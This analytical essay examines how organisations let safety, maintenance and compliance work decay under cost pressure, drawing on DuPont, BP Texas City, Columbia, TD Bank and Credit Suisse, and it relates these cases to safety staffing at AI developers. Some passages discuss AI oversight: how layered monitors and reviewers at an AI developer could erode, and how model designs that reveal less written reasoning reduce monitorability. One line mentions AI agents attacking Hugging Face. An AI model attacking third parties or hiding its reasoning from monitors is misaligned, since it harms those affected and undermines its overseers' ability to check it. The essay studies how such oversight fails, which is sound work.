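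The decline reinforces itself only if each missing point takes more than 0.1 units of work, the same figure as the yearly rate of decay. Below that, the team eventually recovers if its old budget is restored. Nobody knows either number for safety work at an AI developer, so the model can't predict whether a real team would recover. But it gives a reason to check how much of a safety team's week goes on problems that earlier work would have prevented.

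### Why managers blame the staff

In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman (2002) ask why experienced managers fall into the trap and stay there. They report 64 interviews with 56 people in a division of a US carmaker that designed and made electronic components. The division had run two improvement programmes under the same senior executive, one in manufacturing and one in product development. In manufacturing, the average time to make a product fell from about fifteen days to less than one between 1988 and 1995. The product development programme missed most of its goals. Engineers there had to learn new design software, document their designs for reuse and keep project-management records, all on top of their normal work. Many thought the new process was good but that they had no time to follow it, while their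 managers thought the engineers lacked discipline.

According to the paper, people look for causes that are close to the effect in time and place. They can see the worker standing next to a faulty part, but not the maintenance that somebody skipped last spring. Psychologists use the term "fundamental attribution error" for the habit of blaming a person instead of the circumstances, although Repenning and Sterman acknowledge that researchers still dispute how fundamental it is and to what extent it is an error.

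Experience can then strengthen the mistake. In an example from the 2001 paper, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker and pressures them to work harder. The workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by dropping training and process improvement. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and concludes that each worker had been holding back six hours a week, when they had held back only two. Some months later, the neglected process starts to fail and output slips again, so the manager, who has learned that pressure works, applies more of it.

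Staff under this pressure have reasons to hide the work they have dropped. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress review the "liars' club" because everyone hid defects, hoping somebody else would have to admit to theirs first. Companies also tend to promote people who rescue late projects, and those people favour others like themselves.

Prevention has further disadvantages. A pile of defective parts gets in people's way, but the flaw in the process that produces them is invisible. Repairing a defect also gives a quick and fairly certain result, and it recovers money the company has already spent. The same could be true at an AI developer. When an agent's action is blocked, it appears in a queue and someone can clear it within hours, but the queue doesn't show why reviewers understand fewer of these actions than they did last year.

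The evidence for this explanation is detailed but narrow. The researchers deliberately chose one dramatic success and one failure, and they interviewed people after both programmes had ended, when everyone knew the results. To limit the distortion, they compared the interviews with records from the time and let interviewees check the written cases. But the records were extensive for manufacturing and thin for product development, so the account of the failure relies heavily on what people remembered. The managers may have been partly right about discipline.

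### What happened when plants restored the work

The chemical company DuPont provides stronger evidence because some of its plants can serve as a comparison. A 1991 internal study found that DuPont spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in the industry, yet its equipment was available 10% to 15% less of the time. Repenning and Sterman attribute this to cost cuts that began after the 1973 oil crisis. Plants had to fix critical equipment when it broke, so maintenance managers cut planned maintenance instead. Breakdowns then increased, and mechanics spent more of their time on repairs.

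A team at DuPont built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a workshop game in which players could watch costs rise before they fell. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the time between pump failures grew by an average of 12% with each doubling of operating experience, and maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%. At 23 comparable plants without the programme, the time between failures grew by 5% and costs rose by 7%. Repenning and Sterman don't mention random assignment, so the better-run plants may have volunteered. Pump failures are also frequent enough to measure, which makes them a much easier case than a risk that appears once in twenty years.

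BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, took up the same programme in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the managers had seen this happen in the game and carried on. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. These figures come largely from conference papers by people involved in the programme, who had an incentive to present it well. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off surplus butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and how to solve it for eight years.

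At DuPont, the programme's success put it at risk. A member of the modelling team complained that as soon as problems decreased, the company would take people away and the problems would return. Company-wide job cuts later limited how far the programme could spread. An AI developer could likewise cut posts from a safety team because the team had prevented incidents.

### Drift towards the limit of safe operation

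Managers in the capability trap misread their own results, but the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that an organisation can move towards an accident even if everyone in it makes sensible decisions. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures daily work as movement inside a space with three limits. Beyond the first the company goes bankrupt, beyond the second the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Management pushes people away from bankruptcy by asking for efficiency, and the staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures tend to move work towards the safety limit. People vary their methods a little every day and keep the variations that save money or effort.

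Most people can tell when money is short or when they are exhausted, but the safety limit is much harder to see. Hazardous industries use several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster, so someone who skips a check usually sees no effect because the other layers still hold. Whether skipping it is safe depends on what people in other departments have skipped, which that person can't see either. Rasmussen uses the example of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, where staff responsible for the ship, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each tried to do their own part more cheaply. He expects layered protection to decay wherever pressure to cut costs dominates.

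A similar thing could happen with AI agents. Suppose a developer relies on an automated monitor, a human reviewer and a pre-release test. The reviewer reads less because the monitor catches most problems, the monitoring team accepts more misses because the test comes later, and the testers shorten their work because the other two checks came first. Each decision is reasonable if the other two checks are as strong as they used to be.

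Rasmussen doubts that extra safety margin is a lasting remedy, because people adapt and use it up. He thinks safety campaigns work only while they keep up the pressure. He prefers to identify the limits, make them visible to the people doing the work, and let those people practice working near them. This is harder when nobody knows where the limits are. A team at an AI developer is roughly in that position when it tries to decide how much of the company's automated research staff need to understand.

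Rasmussen's evidence is mainly accidents. Besides Zeebrugge, he cites the inquiries into Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, and concludes that drift under cost pressure caused these accidents, rather than a coincidence of unrelated errors. This is a weak test, since an organisation that drifted and then corrected itself would not be on the list. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, but the simulation assumes the pressures Rasmussen described, so it can only show that they would be enough to cause drift if they exist.

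Evidence against the theory would have to come from watching organisations before anything goes wrong. Suppose researchers counted skipped checks and overdue inspections at twenty companies for ten years. If the companies under the most cost pressure did not lose more of their safety margin than the others, Rasmussen would be wrong about the main cause. His theory would also be weaker if most accidents involved failures unrelated to savings. The researchers would need to measure the pressure at the start. Otherwise a defender of the theory could explain any company that stayed safe by saying that its safety campaign must have been strong enough.

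### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) records in unusual detail what the refinery had stopped paying for. Merritt (2007), who chaired the Board, added staffing figures in testimony to Congress.

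| What the refinery cut | Period | Size of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 1992–2000 | 84% |
| Capital spending on health, safety, environment and safe operation | 1992–2002 | 78% |
| Fixed costs, such as pay, training and routine maintenance | 1992–1999 | 52% |
| Total maintenance spending | 1990s | 41% |
| Training posts | not given | nearly 75% |
| Control-board operators for the unit and a neighbouring one | 1999 | from two to one |

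Amoco made most of the 1990s cuts at the refinery, which it owned until it merged with BP at the end of 1998. BP then told its refineries to cut fixed costs by a further 25%, and in 2001 it gave the one remaining operator a third unit to watch. Amoco had made many of the decisions behind the explosion more than seven years before it happened.

BP's own analysts described something very like a capability trap. In 2002 they linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance. They found that spending had risen since 2000, but mainly because of new energy and environmental projects and overruns from unplanned events such as equipment failures. Another internal study that year counted more than 80 oil or gas leaks in 2000 and 2001, warned of a major accident and recommended an extra $235 million for maintenance. Within months BP's head of refining told managers that the business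 was in "crisis mode" financially, and the manager of the area where the explosion later happened ordered more savings, including an end to new training courses.

The refinery's process safety group had five people, including its manager. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and leaks at the plant, as opposed to personal injuries such as falls. The group ran hazard studies and audits, and oversaw the system for checking the safety of 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant each year, or 300 to 400 per person. It tracked measures such as overdue inspections and tests of relief valves, but these did not affect anyone's bonus. Cost made up 50% of the bonus and safety 10%, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure that counted towards it was the rate of personal injuries. A manager who spent money to prevent an explosion would therefore have reduced the cost part of their bonus without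 increasing the safety part, much like the engineer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

The injury rate also made the refinery look safer than it was. A panel that BP asked to examine safety at its American refineries, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable, as quoted by CBS News. Sprains and falls happen every month and depend largely on how people behave, while an explosion depends on valves, instruments and how many people watch them. The panel also warned that people may become complacent after a long time without a process accident (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

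In 2001, managers at Texas City said that a worker would die within three or four years unless the site improved. But they blamed unsafe acts by workers for 90% of injuries and asked for more observation of how people worked. In 2004, staff filed 48,000 of these observations, which typically did not cover process safety. Blaming workers in this way is close to the error that Repenning and Sterman describe, although the 90% may well be accurate for the minor injuries the managers were counting.

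According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*, a BP spokesman said that the company's own investigation had not identified earlier budget decisions as a critical factor or an immediate cause, and that a 70% fall in injury rates had led managers to believe the refinery was improving. Budget decisions may not have been an immediate cause, but BP had removed a second operator's post to save money, and that operator might have noticed the level rising in the tower that overfilled. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) blamed failings at all levels of the company and wanted regulators to require refineries and chemical plants to assess how job and budget cuts affect safety.

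### Columbia

NASA's safety staff had a different weakness. They depended on the programme they were supposed to check. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The shuttle programme had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and its workforce, including contractors, had shrunk from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002.

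Foam had come off on most of the earlier flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Because those shuttles returned safely, managers gradually began to treat the foam as a maintenance problem instead of a danger. The safety staff were poorly placed to object, since much of their money came from the shuttle programme. The Board recommended an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. It also wanted NASA's central safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. A larger safety group that still relied on the programme for its budget would probably have found it just as hard to object.

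The Columbia and Texas City inquiries reached similar conclusions about organisational culture, but they were not entirely independent. Two of the eleven members of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, Nancy Leveson and Douglas Wiegmann, had also consulted on the Columbia investigation, according to the panel.

### Accidents without comparison cases

Both inquiries started from a disaster and worked backwards. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee, which psychologists call hindsight bias. After an explosion, a memo about overdue inspections looks like a clear warning, but beforehand it was one of hundreds competing for attention.

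The lack of comparison cases is at least as serious a problem. Suppose 60 of 100 refineries made deep cuts to maintenance, and five of the 100 later exploded for unrelated reasons. On average, three of those five would have made cuts. Investigators there would find years of savings followed by an explosion, and each report would be accurate and persuasive. Refineries that halved their maintenance and ran safely for twenty years don't get public inquiries. Major accidents are also too rare for the accident record alone to settle whether maintenance cuts cause them.

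This objection is weaker for Texas City than for most cases because much of the evidence dates from before the 2005 explosion. In 2002, BP's staff had already connected the cuts to the refinery's condition. But other refineries may have had equally alarming reports and no explosion, and the only way to find out would be to search their files.

BP's other refineries could have provided a better test. Some of their leaders resisted the 25% cut, and one considered it unsafe and refused to make it in full, while Texas City came close to the target. Researchers could compare leaks and overdue inspections at the refineries that cut most and least. DuPont's plants show that such a comparison is possible. There is fairly strong evidence that cutting maintenance makes equipment less reliable, but much weaker evidence that a particular staff cut causes a particular disaster.

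### Readable reasoning at OpenAI

Safety checks, such as those on a model's written reasoning, can also weaken when a developer changes the model they depend on. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's researchers used this reasoning to investigate their agents' attack on Hugging Face. That same summer, some people at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps.

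Three safety researchers at OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, said they had warned colleagues that such designs could speed up capabilities and make models harder to understand or control. By August, Balesni and others had written a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. On September 1, 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", but he also worried about an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor. It is unclear from the two accounts how much of Astra's reasoning staff can still follow.

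That autumn OpenAI dismissed all three researchers after investigating leaks about its model designs. The company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI's leaders had cited their use of disappearing messages on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved the app but that this was not the only reason. Wang said the company told her it had dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, and that she had asked it almost a year earlier to remove her access. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right.

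The dismissals could affect safety whatever the reason for them. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and the Journal does not quote the colleagues. But if he is right, OpenAI's managers will hear about problems later than they otherwise would, as managers did at the company with the liars' club.

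Rasmussen's account fits the case better than the capability trap. A developer gains a competitive advantage from a more powerful design, and the industry has not agreed how much readable reasoning it can safely give up. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's research leaders agree with the three researchers that keeping models monitorable needs a commitment from the whole industry. This suggests that the leaders feel the same pressure.

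There is no public sign that a staff shortage played a part. OpenAI's count of safety workweeks was rising at the time, so its models could have become harder to monitor even as its safety effort grew. The company has not published how many people work on keeping reasoning readable, or whether it has replaced the three. Without a headcount, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI lost half of a team of six or 5% of a team of sixty.

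## How banks decide the size of their risk and compliance functions

Banks also have to staff work whose neglect may not show for years, but their supervisors can inspect their files and tell them to fix problems. A bank's second line, its separate risk and compliance staff, is therefore under more outside pressure than a safety team at an AI developer. Banks seldom publish how they decide the size of this staff. Supervisory rules, consultants' surveys and court documents show which factors go into the decision, though each bank probably weighs them differently.

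### From required tasks to posts

Much of the work is compulsory. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, expects a risk function to identify the bank's material risks, measure its exposure to them, develop a framework of limits and monitor what the business does, according to the text reproduced by Better Regulation. US law also requires every bank to have an anti-money-laundering programme. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* in its 2024 case against TD Bank lists the programme's five minimum parts: internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training, independent audits and checks on customers.

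To estimate headcount from a list of tasks, a bank needs to know the volume of each task. In money-laundering control, software compares transactions with a set of rules, which banks call scenarios, and produces an alert when a transaction matches one. An analyst then decides whether to investigate further or report the transaction to the authorities. If a hypothetical bank gets 200,000 alerts a year and each takes 45 minutes to review, the work takes 150,000 hours. At 1,500 hours a year per analyst, the bank needs 100 analysts.

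But the bank also chooses the scenarios, so it partly chooses its own workload. If it raises the dollar thresholds and alerts fall by 30%, it needs only 70 analysts working at the same speed. The saving is harmless if the missing 60,000 alerts were all false alarms. If 2% of them deserved a report, the bank now misses 1,200 suspicious cases a year. It can check for missed cases by reviewing a sample of transactions just below the threshold, but this also takes staff.

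A bank's risk appetite, the amount and type of risk its board is willing to accept, should limit such savings. With a written limit on how long an alert may wait for review, the bank could work out how many analysts it needs. But a manager could cut posts without visibly contradicting a general statement that the bank has a low appetite for financial crime, because that statement doesn't imply a number of staff.

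Adding a risk manager may also commit a bank to hiring other staff. McKinsey's *Transforming risk efficiency and effectiveness* describes the expansion of banks' risk functions as often "two for one", because new second-line risk managers created requirements that the business had to hire first-line staff to carry out. Those staff then needed more oversight.

Chief risk officers also compare their staffing with that of other banks. ProSight's *How to Right-Size Your Risk Function* recommends McKinsey's survey findings as a staffing benchmark, along with McKinsey's warning that "adding more people does not necessarily lead to better risk management." When examiners issue a US bank a "matter requiring attention," which is a formal instruction to correct a problem, the chief risk officer can also ask for staff to fix it and point to a deadline set outside the bank.

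The board usually gives final approval to the risk governance framework, though not necessarily to each post. Under the heightened standards of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, the board or one of its committees should approve this framework, the risk appetite statement and a programme for managing talent. Executives then turn these into budgets, and the board may never look closely at how they do so.

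### What the rules say about resources

None of the main supervisory texts sets a minimum number or percentage of risk staff. BIS's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* summarises the Basel Committee's call for a risk function with "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board". The European Banking Authority similarly asks for an adequate number of qualified people in control functions in its guidelines on internal governance. The OCC's standards describe the duties of business units, independent risk managers and internal auditors in detail, according to the Federal Register (2025), but leave the size of each group to the bank. They do specify that the board should have at least two independent directors.

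A fixed percentage of staff would be easy to check, but it would fit few banks well. A lender with a million similar mortgages can automate much of its risk work, while a dealer in complicated derivatives may need a specialist for every few traders. A bank could also meet the percentage by changing job titles. But if a rule asks only for "sufficient" resources, a supervisor has to show that they are insufficient, which is difficult while nothing has gone wrong.

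US supervisors have been loosening their requirements. In December 2025 the OCC proposed applying its heightened standards only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, up from $50 billion. This would reduce the number of covered institutions from 38 to eight, although the OCC could still apply the standards to smaller banks with highly complex or unusually risky operations. The American Bankers Association supported the change but wanted the OCC to consider dropping the standards altogether, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges OCC to rescind heightened supervisory standards threshold* (2026). The standards were still in the OCC's regulations on August 24, 2026.

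Three days later, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) finished a broader rule. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that it directs examiners towards material financial risks. To call a practice unsafe or unsound under the rule, the agencies must generally show that it departs from prudent standards and has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or threatens the deposit insurance fund with a material loss. According to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Finalize Standards For Unsafe Or Unsound Practices And MRAs* (2026), the rule takes effect on November 2, 2026, and is meant to shift supervision away from faults in policies, processes or documentation alone.

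Supporters of the change have a reasonable argument. The OCC says that detailed standards took up time that boards could have spent on the bank's real exposures. It cites 2023 congressional testimony, given after several banks had failed, that examiners had concentrated overwhelmingly on processes and neglected the underlying finances. The agencies also vary the standard by bank. Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, And Enforcement Framework* (2026) explains that examiners need to show less harm as a bank's complexity and other risks increase.

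For slow-failing risks, though, an understaffed team looks like a process fault for years before it affects the bank's accounts, and if the harm falls on outsiders, it may never affect the accounts much. Money laundering is a partial exception because failing to control it breaks the law. The OCC has proposed a separate rule on legal violations, which would distinguish "substantive" from "technical" ones. Whether examiners can still object early to a shortage of compliance staff will depend a good deal on how they separate the two.

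EY (2026) quotes a chief risk officer who said that regulation used to take up risk meetings, which now deal with strategy and "how to grow the business". A risk function that helps the bank grow may get funding more easily, but it will also have more reason to spend it on risks the business already cares about.

### McKinsey's survey of risk staffing

Most figures on how banks staff their risk and compliance functions come from consultancies. McKinsey's *Global risk productivity survey* covers more than 40 banks with average assets of $1.1 trillion, including 15 that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The median bank's risk staff, as a share of all employees, was only 0.1 percentage points lower than in earlier surveys, or 100 people in a bank of 100,000.

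The total was stable, but there were large shifts between types of risk. The table shows McKinsey's yearly averages for 2020 to 2023 and what they add up to over three years.

| Type of risk | Average change in staff per year | Change over three years | Main reasons McKinsey gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (borrowers fail to repay) | −7% | −20% | Automation; business units take over more decisions |
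| Market risk (prices move against the bank) | +3% | +9% | More work on collecting and using data |
| Operational risk (failures of people, systems or suppliers) | +11% | +37% | Closer supervision; cyber and supplier risks |

A bank that started with 500 people on credit risk and 250 on operational risk, and followed these averages, would have ended with 402 and 342. Its total would have barely changed, from 750 to 744. McKinsey's numbers don't reconcile exactly, since it also reports that market-risk staff grew by almost 5% a year as a share of employees, but the shift from credit to operational risk is clear.

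Operational-risk teams had been shrinking before this. McKinsey's *The next frontier in risk efficiency*, which used a 2021 survey, found that they averaged 0.25% of employees, and that this share had fallen over two years because several banks had handed monitoring and testing to their business units. Within a few years, banks were expanding these teams again. McKinsey links the growth to new rules and to capital requirements for operational risk, which rose by 15% in Europe between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. After a digital disruption at one bank in 2023, Singapore's supervisor multiplied the operational-risk figure used to set that bank's capital by 1.8. The threat of such a penalty gives a bank a financial reason to prevent the next failure, although the one in Singapore followed an outage that everyone could see.

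Supervisors can also push banks to staff slower risks. McKinsey reports that the European Central Bank has begun fining banks that fall short on managing climate risk, and that about 30% of the surveyed banks named climate as a new priority. Resources for a group of risks that includes climate grew by slightly more than 5%, much more slowly than resources for operational risk. The group is too broad to show how much of the increase went to climate.

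The survey also found that banks with small risk functions had tended to add people while banks with large ones had cut them, so staffing was converging on the median. Banks may be learning the right size from one another, but staffing would also converge if they were only copying one another. For example, if two banks with risk staff at 2% and 4% of employees both move halfway to a median of 3%, they end at 2.5% and 3.5% without having learned anything about how many people their own risks require. If the whole industry is understaffed, every bank near the median will take reassurance from the benchmark, and the most careful banks will see it as a reason to cut.

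McKinsey says that European supervisors used their own benchmarks to press the largest banks to add risk staff. These benchmarks are the closest thing in the survey to an official staffing number. They could correct for understaffing shared across banks if the supervisors worked out how many people the tasks require, but not if they only compared banks with one another, which is also the weakness of private benchmarks.

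McKinsey's *A fast-track risk-management transformation to counter the COVID-19 crisis* reports that the banks with the strongest risk operations had 10% to 15% fewer staff than the banks it compared them with. McKinsey sells advice on making risk functions more efficient, so its interpretation deserves some caution. Good data and simple products could produce both strong controls and small teams, so a bank with poor data would not become one of the strongest just by cutting its team by 15%.

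### Headcounts that banks disclose

McKinsey's pandemic-era article puts second-line risk staff at about 2% to 3% of a bank's employees, not counting compliance and financial-crime staff. In the later survey, credit risk staff make up around 1.2% of a bank's employees and about 45% of its risk staff. This implies that risk staff are roughly 2.7% of employees, which is consistent with the earlier range.

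The counts that banks publish can be much higher. In his letter to shareholders for 2015, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, wrote that the number of people associated with controls had grown from 24,000 in 2011 to 43,000. The bank had about 235,000 employees at the time, so control staff made up 18% of the total, almost seven times the share implied by McKinsey's survey. "Controls" is a much broader category than second-line risk management and can include people in business units, so the difference does not necessarily mean that JPMorgan had hired seven times as many risk managers as other banks.

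Banks in the European Union have to disclose how many of their material risk-takers work in independent control functions, but that category includes only staff whose decisions can significantly affect the bank's risk. The figures would normally exclude a junior analyst who reviews alerts all day. Anyone comparing two banks therefore has to check what each number includes, much as with safety staff at AI developers.

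### Authority and losses in the financial crisis

The best-known statistical study of bank risk functions measures their standing and leaves out their size. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined just over 70 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. They collected six facts about each one from its public filings:

- whether it had a chief risk officer;
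- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had banking experience;
- whether that committee met more often than was usual at other banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli combined these six measures into an index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures as much as possible of the variation the measures share. They then compared the index with each bank's tail risk, measured as its average share-price return on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

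Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was also associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next year.

This is fairly good evidence that the standing of a risk function predicts losses, but weaker evidence that it prevents them. A cautious board might both pay its risk officer well and avoid risky mortgages, and it would have avoided them even with a weaker officer. Ellul and Yerramilli partly deal with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any difference in culture that stays constant. It doesn't remove a change in the attitude of a bank's leaders that strengthens the risk function and reduces risk at about the same time. Only something like a rule that forced some banks, chosen for unrelated reasons,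 to strengthen their risk officers would show whether doing so prevents losses.

The study also concerns credit and market losses, which appeared in the banks' own accounts within a few years. It gives no direct evidence about harm to outsiders.

### TD Bank's flat budgets

TD Bank is an unusually well-documented case of a company that did not pay for work on a slow-failing risk. In October 2024, when it was the tenth-largest bank in the United States, it pleaded guilty over its anti-money-laundering controls. It agreed to pay a total of $3.1 billion to the Justice Department and three other agencies (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The bank accepted the department's statement of facts as true.

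Senior executives at the parent group enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which every department's budget was supposed to stay the same from year to year. The group's chief anti-money-laundering officer set the budget for his function, and the officer responsible for the US programme needed his approval to hire staff. In their self-assessments, both officers boasted of keeping costs flat without taking on more risk than the bank allowed. The bank spent less on the US programme in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while its profits grew by about 26%.

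Compliance spending mattered because TD Bank's monitoring system did not keep up with changes in its business. From at least 2014 until late 2022, the bank added no new monitoring scenarios and removed at least nine. Executives mostly approved changes that would reduce the number of alerts and the cost of reviewing them. The system also did not cover most cheque activity or any domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that handles payments such as wages and bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, worth about $18.3 trillion.

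Many of those transactions were low-risk. But if they had produced alerts at the same rate as the monitored 8%, covering all of them would have multiplied the number of alerts by more than 12, which no flat budget could have paid for. Leaving them out therefore also kept the apparent need for staff down. Anyone who looked only at alerts per analyst could have concluded that the team was a sensible size for its workload.

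When TD Bank did extend its monitoring, it spent little. In 2017 it began to offer Zelle, a person-to-person payment service, and in 2020 it added Zelle payments to two monitoring scenarios designed for suspicious wire transfers. These flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. The bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in 30 days, so those payments could hardly ever trigger the scenarios. Staff kept asking for a proper Zelle scenario, but managers shelved the idea towards the end of 2021, on the grounds that there was no visible risk or regulatory requirement to justify it.

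Supervisors, auditors and consultants had been warning the bank for years.

| Year | Warning | What TD Bank did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Two federal agencies imposed a $37.5 million penalty over a missed fraud, and one criticised poorly resourced and trained staff | Made no effective change to its monitoring system |
| 2015 | The OCC told it to improve monitoring of high-risk customers | Shelved the project in 2016 for lack of resources and in 2017 partly over cost; never completed it |
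| 2018 | The OCC linked delays in technology projects to nearly all of the programme's open problems | Over the next four years, tested the thresholds of only one of about 40 scenarios |
| 2019 | The chief anti-money-laundering officer wrote of a "historical underspend" | Postponed two monitoring projects to save money in 2020; never completed them |
| 2020 | Internal auditors found scenario reviews outstanding since 2017 | Had not resolved the findings a year later |

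All three lines of defence existed, and internal audit did its job reasonably well. The second line's leaders had accepted the cost target as a measure of their own performance, so nobody who wanted to spend more had the power to do so. Lower-ranking staff proposed many of the missing controls, but their managers rejected the proposals.

Some of the crime was obvious to people in the branches. One launderer, Da Ying Sze, moved about $474 million through TD Bank between 2018 and early 2021, sometimes depositing more than $1 million in cash in a day. He gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards. In 2020 one branch manager told another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL," and another told his superiors that his tellers no longer felt comfortable handling the transactions. The officer in charge of the US programme received regular reports that year showing that Sze's network was an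 extreme outlier in its purchases of bank cheques. She did not read them carefully because she wrongly assumed that other executives were getting them too.

Three networks together moved at least $671 million of suspected criminal money through the bank. Sze told investigators that he had tried numerous institutions and that TD Bank was by far the most permissive. His word is not ideal evidence, but it compares the bank with others, which most accounts of corporate failure don't do. Prosecutors wrote the agreed statement to support a conviction, and no trial tested it. It is much stronger evidence about the budget, where it quotes emails and spending records from the time, than about how much crime a properly funded programme would have stopped.

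The bank eventually had to pay far more attention to cost than a fine alone would have required, because the OCC also limited the size of its US business. Financial Services Perspectives (2024) suggested that this cap might reduce the bank's value more than the penalties did. But the consequences came about ten years after the first flat budget. An executive who kept costs down in 2015 could have received several good performance reviews and left long before then.

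The OCC's heightened standards applied to TD Bank for most of this period and did not prevent the failure, which supports the complaint that detailed rules can produce a programme that looks adequate only on paper. But the OCC found many of the problems, and its main shortcoming was letting the bank leave them unresolved. The bank's staff told examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that the scenarios for high-risk customers were in development. TD Bank's US assets are well below $700 billion, so it would fall outside the standards under the 2025 proposal unless the OCC chose to include it.

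### Credit Suisse and Archegos

TD Bank's controls did not detect what was happening, but at Credit Suisse the controls worked and the people who received the warnings did not act on them. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos Capital Management, the private investment firm of the trader Bill Hwang, failed. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated the loss for a special committee of the bank's board, which published the report that July.

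Archegos held its largest positions through swaps, contracts under which Credit Suisse paid it the gains on a set of shares and collected the losses. To protect itself, the bank required collateral, called margin. In 2019 it agreed to lower the margin on Archegos's swaps to about 7.5% of their initial value, and the amount did not rise automatically as the positions grew. Archegos put most of its money into a handful of companies. When the share price of one of them, ViacomCBS, fell by about half within a week, the margin was far too small to cover the losses.

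Credit Suisse's systems had shown for months that Archegos, a client that earned it less than $20 million in 2020, was over its risk limits, often far over. A committee of senior business and risk managers discussed Archegos in September 2020 and did not return to it until March 2021. In February, the unit that managed risk within the trading business proposed a new contract under which the collateral required would rise with the risk. Archegos put off the calls to discuss it, and nobody at the bank insisted on holding them. Meanwhile, Credit Suisse kept making new trades with Archegos and paid it billions of dollars of its gains, although the existing contract would have let the bank demand more collateral at short notice.

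Staffing played a part. The report criticised the bank for losing experienced people from its risk teams and tending to give junior staff more responsibility than they were ready for. Someone new to a job may see that a limit has been exceeded but not know how to confront a senior trader about it. But the investigators concluded that the bank did not lack risk controls or information. Risk managers treated breaches as something to explain to and negotiate with the business, and several who raised concerns let them drop when the business promised to deal with them.

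The report is imperfect evidence because it was written with hindsight, after a disaster, and commissioned by a committee of the board, which was ultimately responsible for the bank's controls. But it is detailed about who knew what and when, and critical of both the business and the risk function. Credit Suisse reacted quickly after the loss, dismissing nine people and cancelling or recovering about $70 million in pay. It did so because the loss was large, immediate and easy to trace, unlike anything that happened at TD Bank before the prosecution.

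More analysts would probably have helped TD Bank, which had left most of its transactions unexamined and had no capacity to build new monitoring scenarios. At Credit Suisse, ten more analysts would mainly have produced more reports of breaches that managers already knew about. A rule against new trades with any client over its limit would have kept the client's position from growing, and the existing staff could have enforced it.

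## Comparing staffing ratios in banks and AI developers

By the simplest comparison, safety staff make up a larger share of employees at AI developers than risk staff do at banks. Risk staff make up roughly 2.7% of a bank's employees, judging by the share who work on credit risk. A 2021 McKinsey survey measured the ratio directly and found a median of 2.6%, with more than nine in ten banks between 1.6% and 3.5%. Glass.ai estimated from a web crawl that safety staff were about 3.4% of employees at four AI developers, which is near the top of McKinsey's range for banks.

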